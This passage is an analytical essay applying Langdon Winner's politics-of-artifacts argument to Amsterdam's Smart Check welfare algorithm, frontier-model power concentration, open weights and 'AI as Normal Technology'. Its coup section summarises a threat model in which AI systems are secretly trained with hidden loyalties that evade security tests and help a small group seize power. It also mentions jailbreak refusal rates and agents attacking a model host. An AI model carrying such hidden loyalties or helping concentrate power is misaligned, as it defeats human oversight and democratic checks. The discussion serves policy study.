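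The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each fact about an applicant adds to the score. Smart Check used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous welfare claims. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could indicate them, such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then had to confirm that the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

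A model without nationality among its inputs can still treat nationalities differently. Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published these results for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
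| Flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against foreigners. The last row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city decided to equalise the figures in the second row, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

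The rows could not all be equal at once. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 30 per cent of these people in each group, the third row would be equal, but the second would be 16 per cent for Dutch applicants and 12 per cent for the rest. Choosing which row to equalise is a political decision. The city's labels are also open to doubt, because it admitted that deciding what "needed investigating" was partly subjective.

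In this test the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This removed nearly all of the difference by nationality on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children, a difference the city had not tried to correct.

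### The welfare recipients' objections and the trial

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters. In March 2022, before the city had run its first bias test, the council advised it to stop. Members said only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. They also objected to using the applicant's year of birth.

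The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. The elected city council learned of the trial only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch nationals fared worse than foreigners. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The designers had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had proved justified, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have reduced flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

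The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable, reporting that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to check, because it published its code and the totals that the city had calculated for it. However, the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could not properly compare the two over the same period.

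"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 male applicants and 146 of 800 female applicants, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time, even if the model treated both sexes alike. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to find out whether the model was biased.

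In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city had asked for advice, recommended that it stop the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended it later that month. The city could not show that the model did not discriminate, and he said he would have found it hard to defend a model with an enormous bias. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

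### Who was heard, and who paid for the delay

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could criticise Smart Check more than a year before it affected anyone's application. Parents claiming childcare benefits could object only after officials had withheld their money, and only to the decision in their own case. Winner thought constructivists overlooked groups without a voice, and these parents were one such group. The ombudsman's office raised concerns about the childcare system in 2013 and 2017, but the tax authority kept using the model until late 2019.

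The city overruled the Participation Council and went ahead with a trial of Smart Check, so consultation alone did not stop the system. The alderman stopped it after the trial, when he had disappointing results and a national scandal to consider. Early consultation did get some variables removed, and it may have mattered more than a later right of appeal would have. *Automatically disadvantaged*, from the Max Planck Society, reports a study in which a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

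Both models were easy to switch off. Amsterdam still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications, and the tax authority dropped its model when it needed the staff for other work. Neither model had the kind of lock-in that protected light-water reactors. The childcare debts were much harder to undo, because officials had been creating them for years with the courts' approval.

In December 2020 the government promised every parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000. A special agency was still handling compensation four years later, and the government had not yet decided whether people deserved a payment simply because the model had selected them. The finance minister's €2.75 million fine went back to the state, so none of it went to the victims.

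Amsterdam estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000 in its own resources, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Taxpayers bore most of the burden, but the trial also put some applicants through needless investigations, and another year of testing would have meant more of them. Stopping, however, meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

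Two cases can't establish that the bias tests and the consultation led to the better outcome in Amsterdam. The childcare system selected nearly 93,000 applications over six and a half years under a national law, while Smart Check handled about 1,600 in a few months. Smart Check might have done serious harm if the city had used it for as long. The cases also aren't independent, because Amsterdam's officials were trying to avoid another childcare scandal. People who expect institutions to adapt to AI can point to what the city learned, but the city learned it partly from harm that the parents had already suffered.

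The two cases are also not a random sample. One became famous because it went so badly, and reporters could study the other because the city gave them its files. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested its welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups, and later suspended the model. That fits the same pattern, but nobody knows how many similar systems have gone unnoticed.

The Dutch state has not given up selecting people by risk. Dienst Toeslagen says it receives far too many applications to check them all by hand, and in 2024 it was testing a new model for rent benefit. In January 2024, two months after the alderman stopped Smart Check, Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council. The city government explained that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Its rules for a successor, amended in *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op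 de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), reserve at least six of up to twelve seats for welfare clients or their representatives.

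## Frontier AI models: does the technology favour concentrated power?

Amsterdam's staff could train Smart Check on the city's own records and switch it off without asking anyone outside the city. They could not have built a frontier model, one of the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Only a few companies can build one, and they largely decide who may use it.

Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular form of authority, as he thought the atomic bomb did, from those that merely favour one. Frontier models may neither require nor favour concentrated power. Perhaps a few companies control them only because they currently have the money and chips, and the models would work just as well if others controlled them.

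### The cost of the first copy

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Producing the file is extremely expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing.

If a company spends $1 billion on training a model, it must recover $10 from each customer if it has 100 million of them, while a rival with the same training bill and one million customers must recover $1,000 from each. The tomato harvester favoured large growers in the same way. However, a manufacturer has to build another harvester for every farm, whereas once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Many people can therefore own a model even if very few companies can afford to produce one.

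The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train their models. It also combines the results of many tests into one capability score:

| Model | Released | Weights published | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | No | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | No | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
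| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Yes | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly matched GPT-5 within six months of GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the computation. That was about a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, a far weaker model. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they are far off, Kimi K2.5 would still have taken much less computation to train.

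This does not make it cheap to lead. A company that comes second can read published research and train its model on an earlier model's answers, a practice called distillation. Its savings may depend on somebody else having paid for the first attempt. There will always be few models at the frontier, because the word means the best available. The more useful questions are how far behind the others are and what the leaders can do before the others catch up.

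### Guarding the weights

Anyone who steals the weights of a frontier model gets its abilities without paying to train it. Unlike stealing plutonium, copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced stronger encryption and protection for its models' weights, along with isolated testing environments and restricted network access. The company was preparing GPT-6 Astra, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by the launch in September the company was also monitoring everything the model did internally, and no one could use such a model inside the company until it had passed an alignment evaluation.

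Such precautions require someone with the authority to refuse a colleague access, but they do not determine who that should be. A company could give the decision to its chief executive, require two people to agree, or let an outside inspector veto it.

A developer that publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, does not need to guard them. A model can therefore run without secrecy. A developer needs secrecy to keep the model's abilities to itself, whether for profit or because they are dangerous.

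### Who may use Astra for hacking?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach this level. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal. In one test Astra took control of a computer after its browser opened a single file.

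OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to give a small group of testers first access to its advanced cyber functions. Others would get access to these later through Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers that serve "approved defenders", according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the general release would also be staggered, with selected organisations getting Astra first and paying customers some days later.

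The limits on hacking come mostly from training and from the software around the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden cyber requests. In the company's tests of attempts to get round this training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI also uses software to check for misuse and places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. The company admits that these safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems.

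If a government wants hospitals' security staff to have these functions and wants to keep them from criminals, somebody has to tell the two groups apart. As with the bomb, this requirement is conditional, and it does not determine who decides. At present, a company that sells the model approves who gets full access. A public licensing body could do this instead, under published rules, and hear appeals.

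Unlike the Long Island bridges, Astra is not fixed, since OpenAI can change what it does for a particular user without rebuilding anything. In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) use the sociologist Jenny Davis's vocabulary, in which a low bridge "allows" cars and "refuses" buses. They argue that social media algorithms have politics in a less determinate way because they constantly recalibrate. Being able to change Astra makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets OpenAI withdraw an ability that people have come to depend on.

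### Rulers who no longer need people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not give him money without a proper signature, and a general strike shut down the city. He fled after four days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this kind of obstacle. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

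1. Taking or keeping control of a state requires a great deal of work, such as fighting, policing, collecting taxes and keeping records.
2. Until now rulers have needed many people to do it, and those people could stop a ruler by refusing.
3. AI systems may become able to do the work, with robots for the physical part.
4. Whoever controls the systems could make them loyal to one leader. A head of government might do this openly when replacing officials and soldiers. A developer might do it secretly, by training in a loyalty that security tests fail to detect.
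5. A few people could also keep the best systems to themselves, and so have help with strategy, weapons, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match.

A very small group, or even one person, might then seize power in an established democracy.

McCormick used machines against his union in much the same way. But he still needed unskilled workers to operate them, and a ruler with AI soldiers would still need people to make chips and run the power stations, at least until machines did those jobs too. The third step is a forecast about such machines, and no state has come close to testing it.

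The second step overstates how often people refuse. For years, Dutch officials stopped childcare benefits under a rule that ruined families, and the courts upheld the rule. Replacing those officials with an AI system would have removed a check that was hardly working. But some official can always resign or testify, and a leader who has replaced all of them no longer faces that risk.

The fourth step describes a design choice, and the paper's recommendations treat it as one. The paper recommends that developers forbid such uses, audit models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. These measures would be pointless if AI labour could function only under a single ruler.

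The argument shows that advanced AI could make concentrated rule possible with far fewer supporters, though not that AI requires such rule. This is still a large political effect. Democracies would have to add deliberate protections to replace the one that rulers' need for many supporters used to provide automatically.

### Capital, chips and law

The flyingpenguin blog post *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact* uses Winner's examples to argue against blaming the technology. It compares frontier companies to the Long Island bridges rather than the atomic bomb, because they concentrate power through their financing and ownership, which a working model does not require. Its counterexample is Apertus, a model that two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025 with its weights.

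Apertus shows that a public body can train a useful language model and give it away. It was well short of the frontier, so it doesn't show that a public body could afford to lead, which would depend on a government's willingness to pay. More than twenty countries jointly fund CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which runs one of the most expensive machines in science and publishes its results. A high price limits who can pay, but it doesn't require ownership to be private or held by one party.

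Chips are another bottleneck. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced chips for AI, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China. The export rules are political, but the shortage of manufacturers is partly technical, because the machines are extremely hard to build. Attributing concentration to chips rather than to AI therefore leaves open whether chip technology itself favours concentrated power.

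The best evidence that frontier AI does not technically require concentrated power is how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements suggest a longer delay. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap may be almost twice as large as public tests suggest. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in cyber security at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in earlier tests. Its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the same leading open model, GLM-5.2, and found it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

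Ordinary users may care more about price. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* says that open models are also much cheaper to run. A translator or a small newspaper can therefore run a model as good as last year's best on its own computer, where no supplier can read its files or cut off its access.

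Last year's best model may not be enough for someone competing against others. If two companies are looking for flaws in the same software, the one with the better model may find them first. A few months' lead matters more if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage, for example by taking over government systems, than if rivals catch up before anything important changes. Epoch AI's figure of four months is an average delay, so we can't predict from it which will happen.

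Open weights also answer only part of the argument about coups. They make it harder for a few people to keep the best systems to themselves, but they don't give soldiers and clerks back the power to refuse, because a ruler could replace them with an open model just as well. He might prefer an open model, since he could retrain it to obey orders that its developer had trained it to refuse.

### Why publication is permanent

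In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove the ones people had already downloaded.

A developer that chooses to publish its model's weights gives up the same control. It can delete the download page, but existing copies will keep working. It cannot fix faults in those copies, see how people use them or block people who misuse them. Users can also remove a model's guardrails, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A licence may forbid this, but nobody can enforce it against a criminal they cannot identify.

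Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, and that each attack cost about $1,000. Even if the developer regretted releasing the model, it could do nothing about the copies that others already had.

Publishing a model's weights is therefore a political decision that a developer carries out through an artifact. Shapiro supposedly said that a law is easier to change than a bridge. Published weights are harder to remove than a bridge, because no legislature can be sure of finding every copy. A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, which seems a good reason to wait when the risks are unclear.

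Waiting has political effects too. While a model stays closed, its owner decides who may use it, and customers may build their work around it until leaving becomes expensive. Supporters of open models see the permanence of publication as an advantage, because a later government or new owner can't take the model away. CDT (2024), an American digital rights group, warned that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks might undermine democratic values. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to confining AI to a few developers.

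In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and both sides found support in the incident. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI called this overstated, saying that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as attackers can.

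The four-month delay weakens the case for both policies. If one company keeps a dangerous ability private, another may publish something similar only a few months later. But defenders can use those months to fix flaws, so restricting Astra may be worthwhile even if the restriction cannot last. The people who run the hospital have no vote on whether the model is published or restricted.

### What scholars have shown so far

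Several recent writers have applied Winner's argument to AI. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, writes of AI's "inherent tendencies toward centralization". The cost of training is evidence of such a tendency in frontier models, but "inherent" is too strong for AI as a whole, because anyone can copy and run many good models.

Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, are more careful about government. They argue that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure *requires* a new, more horizontal form of governance but only *attracts* partnerships with private companies. Amsterdam's experience supports the claim about companies. The city paid for Smart Check almost entirely from its own resources, so a private partner was hardly essential. A ministry that wants a frontier model has less choice, but it can still run an open-weight one on its own machines. The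 claim that AI requires horizontal governance is less secure. The Dutch tax authority ran its childcare model for six years inside an ordinary hierarchy. It governed the model badly, but the model worked technically, so horizontal governance looks like something AI should have but can run without.

George Orwell claimed that expensive, complicated weapons such as tanks favour despotism, while rifles and muskets favour democracy. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union applies this claim to AI. ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in 2022, but three years later, in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) found the picture much less clear. He proposed watching whether training remains a huge project, whether people can run good models on their own hardware, and whether open models stay healthy. On the figures from 2026, training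 a frontier model still resembles building a tank, while the other two signs suggest that AI is more like a musket.

His signs are useful because they can change, but they do not show whether a pattern is a tendency of the technology or only temporary, and those two claims need different kinds of evidence.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best released model of the time. This one case shows that a developer can come close to the frontier without keeping its weights secret. To show that enormous spending isn't necessary either, someone would have to train a leading model cheaply without relying on an earlier leader's work.

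If frontier AI tends to concentrate power, it should do so under different laws and sources of money. It would be good evidence if American investors, Chinese planners and European governments all ended up with a few dominant developers. The United States and China have both produced a small group of leaders, but their companies learn from each other and compete for the same kinds of chips, so they hardly count as separate cases. If companies at the frontier spend many times more each year and still lead by about four months, then their spending keeps them ahead without widening their lead.

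If concentration is only a present pattern and not a tendency of the technology, it should shrink when its causes are removed. Suppose several new manufacturers began to sell advanced chips, or governments opened public computing centres to universities. If the number of frontier developers soon rose, that would suggest a shortage of computing power had been holding others back. If the same few companies bought the extra chips and moved further ahead, the case for a technical tendency would be stronger.

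None of this would test the argument about coups, which is more about the people AI replaces than the companies that own it. To test that argument, researchers could count how many employees a police force or ministry needs to carry out an order, and how many of them could still block it. If both numbers fell wherever governments adopted AI, even in countries whose leaders did not want to depend less on their officials, that would be evidence that the technology itself was weakening officials' ability to check their leaders.

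## AI as a normal technology: does the case for adaptation repeat the constructivists' alleged error?

Even if frontier AI concentrates power or weakens officials, governments may have time to respond. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They expect people to stay in control of AI without needing a technical breakthrough or drastic new laws.

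Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor the critics discussed below compare this argument with social constructivism, so the comparison is this report's own.

### Why they expect change to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate what researchers can make AI do from what people do with it. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into a product. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and *diffusion* is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations change to suit it. In slides for a talk on the same argument, Narayanan gives examples of a product (an AI code editor) and of early adoption (people making simple apps for themselves).

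They think each stage has its own speed limit. Institutions are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. With colleagues, they listed about 50 kinds of system used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check, as hospitals found with a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic. It did well in the company's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting sepsis from the doctor's response to it.

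Organisations also change slowly. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little to raise measured productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used it but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

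Some lessons can only come from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of learning, but this took two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads.

None of this assumes that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to join their side because a new model disappoints, or leave it because one impresses. They would have more reason to worry if people quickly adopted AI for consequential tasks, but they had not seen this by 2025. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology, writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

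### Control, resilience and ordinary harm

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they deny that a more capable system must gain more power. People can limit what it is able to do, for example by giving it only the access its task requires, a security principle called *least privilege*. Auditors can examine it before and after release, monitoring software can alert a human when it behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person usually ends up approving actions without checking them. Instead, they expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising the work of AI systems.

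"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. Its proposals include rules for reporting failures, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences against hackers. The paper opposes nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because the knowledge is already widespread and because relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. It favours promoting open-weight models and competing regulators instead, but admits that this would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if it has misjudged the danger.

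They also expect serious harm. They argue that if AI is normal, the most important risks are familiar ones, such as entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. They compare these with the exploitation and inequality of the Industrial Revolution.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, makes a similar argument. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and they say they have no special expertise in AI. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the remedies are less sweeping than either side supposes. But they add that AI can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

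### What they have clarified since

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, because "normal" wrongly suggested that they thought AI was dull or predictable. Chatbots, for example, had already surprised most observers by becoming companions and, in some cases, feeding users' delusions. They also say they should have made it clearer that resilience applies to diffuse social harms as well as to catastrophes.

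In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. They explain in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) that the two views rest on separate arguments. Jobs change slowly because organisations do, but a criminal "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their optimism about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on whether governments prepare. They say governments have been reluctant to prepare, which they blame partly on "sclerosis" in the American federal government.

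Their position on self-improving AI, or at least their emphasis, has also shifted. The guide says the thesis would hold even if AI began improving its own capabilities, although a footnote concedes that this would make the whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) put the condition in the main claim, saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. His example of a discontinuity was self-improvement.

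### Three tests

Winner accused constructivists of neglecting effects, excluded groups and deeper structures of power, and of taking no moral position. The charge of neutrality does not fit Narayanan and Kapoor. They oppose licences for releasing AI models, and they suggest taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. The rest of the alleged error, together with Winner's warning that choices harden, gives three questions to ask about their argument:

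1. Does it treat AI's own properties as making no difference?
2. Does it count only the groups that can take part in adjusting to AI?
3. Does it assume that choices stay open after people have adopted the technology?

### Do AI's properties matter to them?

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to social determinism when they explain systemic harm. They say it arises because people and organisations use AI for their own ends, with AI "merely serving as an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society".

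Calling a technology "merely" an amplifier understates its effect, because an amplifier can change who wins a conflict, especially if it strengthens one side more than the other. McCormick was quarrelling with the iron moulders before he had moulding machines, but the machines helped him end the quarrel. If AI lets an employer watch a thousand workers at once and gives the workers nothing comparable, the employer's wish to watch them explains only part of the result.

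Elsewhere, "AI as Normal Technology" pays close attention to the properties of AI. It argues that developers cannot train a model to refuse every harmful request, because a persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud, and the model writing it lacks the information to distinguish the two. It also argues that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because those require enriched uranium, while the methods for building AI are widely known. Like Winner, the paper reasons from the properties of a technology to what a government can do about it.

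Their comparison with earlier technologies is less secure. They assume that AI resembles those technologies closely enough for the usual patterns to apply, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". Unlike the strict constructivists' rule, this is only a default that evidence about AI could overturn. *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), in the magazine Prospect, offers a possible reason to do so when it calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The developers of a large model often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, whereas an engineer in 1900 could explain why a dynamo had failed.

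They would probably answer that this is a reason to test systems carefully and introduce them slowly, which they already recommend. That is a good answer for a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't cover armies, because they leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that much of it is secret and that it needs separate study. This is reasonable in a single essay, but it excludes the cases where machines most obviously affect who can rule, including those involving soldiers and police in the argument about AI-enabled coups.

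On the whole, "AI as Normal Technology" passes the first test. It doesn't deny that AI has effects of its own, and its thesis would still hold without the word "merely".

### Who takes part in the adjustment?

In the guide, they write that the long path from a new capability to its social effects gives "us (individuals, organizations, institutions, policymakers)" many points of leverage. But individual Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefit had no leverage over the tax authority's risk model, and most had little over the officials who used its results.

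In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rank the parties that could control an AI system, from governments at the top through model developers, application developers and deployers to end users at the bottom. They usually want control to be as low on the list as possible. In the Dutch case, the tax authority was the deployer and its officials were the end users. The parents are not on the list, because the authority used the system on them.

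The same gap weakens their argument about markets. They predict that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". This holds when an organisation suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. The tax authority was not a business, and for years its mistakes harmed the families much more than they harmed the authority itself.

Slow diffusion also does not protect people in this position. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the old-fashioned techniques behind most predictive systems as a sign of caution. But a family can lose its income because of a crude model as easily as a sophisticated one, and the Dutch authority began using its model in 2013, long before the current excitement about AI. Their evidence shows that new methods spread slowly into consequential decisions, but it does not show that harm spreads slowly.

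"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges harms that fall on others. It describes how garment makers, meatpackers and mining companies neglected safety until regulation forced them to pay for it. It also mentions copywriters and translators who have lost work, and recommends compensation and stronger safety nets for people who lose out through automation. A legal scholar points out in Jotwell that the paper's argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The Dutch parliament could have protected the parents without contradicting the paper's thesis.

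Still, most of these people would receive help that somebody else had designed. The main exception is news publishers. Narayanan and Kapoor say publishers are too weak to bargain with AI companies, and suggest that the law could require the companies to negotiate. A welfare claimant needs a similar right to be heard before the system goes into use, a right that members of Amsterdam's Participation Council had for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor could add such a right without changing the rest of their thesis, but as it stands, the argument partly fails the second test.

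### Do choices stay open?

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that when AI enters new areas where the stakes are high, "we can and must regulate them". Its example is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

A stock exchange is unusually easy to correct, since it closes every evening and a regulator can change its rules before it opens again. Their other examples suggest that correction is often harder. They admit that regulators have been slow to act on social media, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm it does. In the guide, they describe American air traffic control as stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

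"AI as Normal Technology" uses the history of electricity to show that adoption is slow, but the same history suggests that reversing it would be slow too. If an organisation needs decades to rebuild its work around a technology, it probably can't undo the change quickly. A factory owner who had spent a fortune on a new layout, retrained the workforce and scrapped the steam engine had less choice than before. The habits, contracts and equipment that slow adoption will later slow any attempt to abandon the technology. Slow diffusion gives institutions more time before a technology is widespread, but it does not make the technology easier to change afterwards.

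In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor worry more that regulation might close off choices than that firms might become dependent on one supplier. They warn that badly timed rules might "prematurely freeze business models" and product categories. Narayanan has since written about supplier dependence with Akash Kapur. Their July 2026 piece on how AI companies may lock in their business customers appears in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays.

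The assumption fails most clearly for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting these models cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government can change its policy on future releases, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Their best reply is that suppressing a release is not really an option either. In May 2026 they wrote that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so a government that suppressed one release would soon face another. That may justify publishing many models, but they are then defending open weights because control would be lost anyway, rather than because people can still steer the technology.

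### From origins to forecasts

Constructivist histories explain where a design came from and show that it could have been different. That does not support the forecast that people can steer the design's effects later. Moses's engineers could have built higher bridges in the 1920s, but we can't infer from this what it would cost to raise them today.

People can control the effects of a design even when the design itself is unavoidable. A steam boiler has to hold pressure, so no inventor could have designed that danger away. But Congress made American steamboats safer in 1852 by requiring inspections, pressure tests and licensed engineers.

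Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes sound as though they make this inference. They reject technological determinism near the start of their essay. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says people have "a lot of collective agency" in shaping what AI does to professions, the economy and democracy. A reader could easily take this claim about agency to follow from the rejection of determinism.

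In the guide, however, they draw a different conclusion from rejecting determinism. They say a technology's social effects come from complicated interactions with people, so nobody can predict those effects from the technology alone. This makes steering harder, and they acknowledge that it makes AI a more serious challenge for institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead base their confidence in steering AI on history, mainly that of industries in which companies cut corners until governments made them stop. History is the right sort of evidence for a forecast, but these cases support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, because institutions often adapted only after many people had died. A fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people in 1911, and the state passed its main factory safety laws over the following years. American companies began selling leaded petrol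 in 1923, and the federal ban on its use in road vehicles took effect in 1996. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that in the early decades of the car, people didn't regard safety as the manufacturers' responsibility.

We also tend to remember industries that regulators eventually brought under control. To estimate how often adaptation works, a historian would have to choose a set of technologies without knowing how each one turned out, then count how many caused lasting harm and measure how long it lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor include one bad case, social media, but a few examples on each side are too few to estimate a rate.

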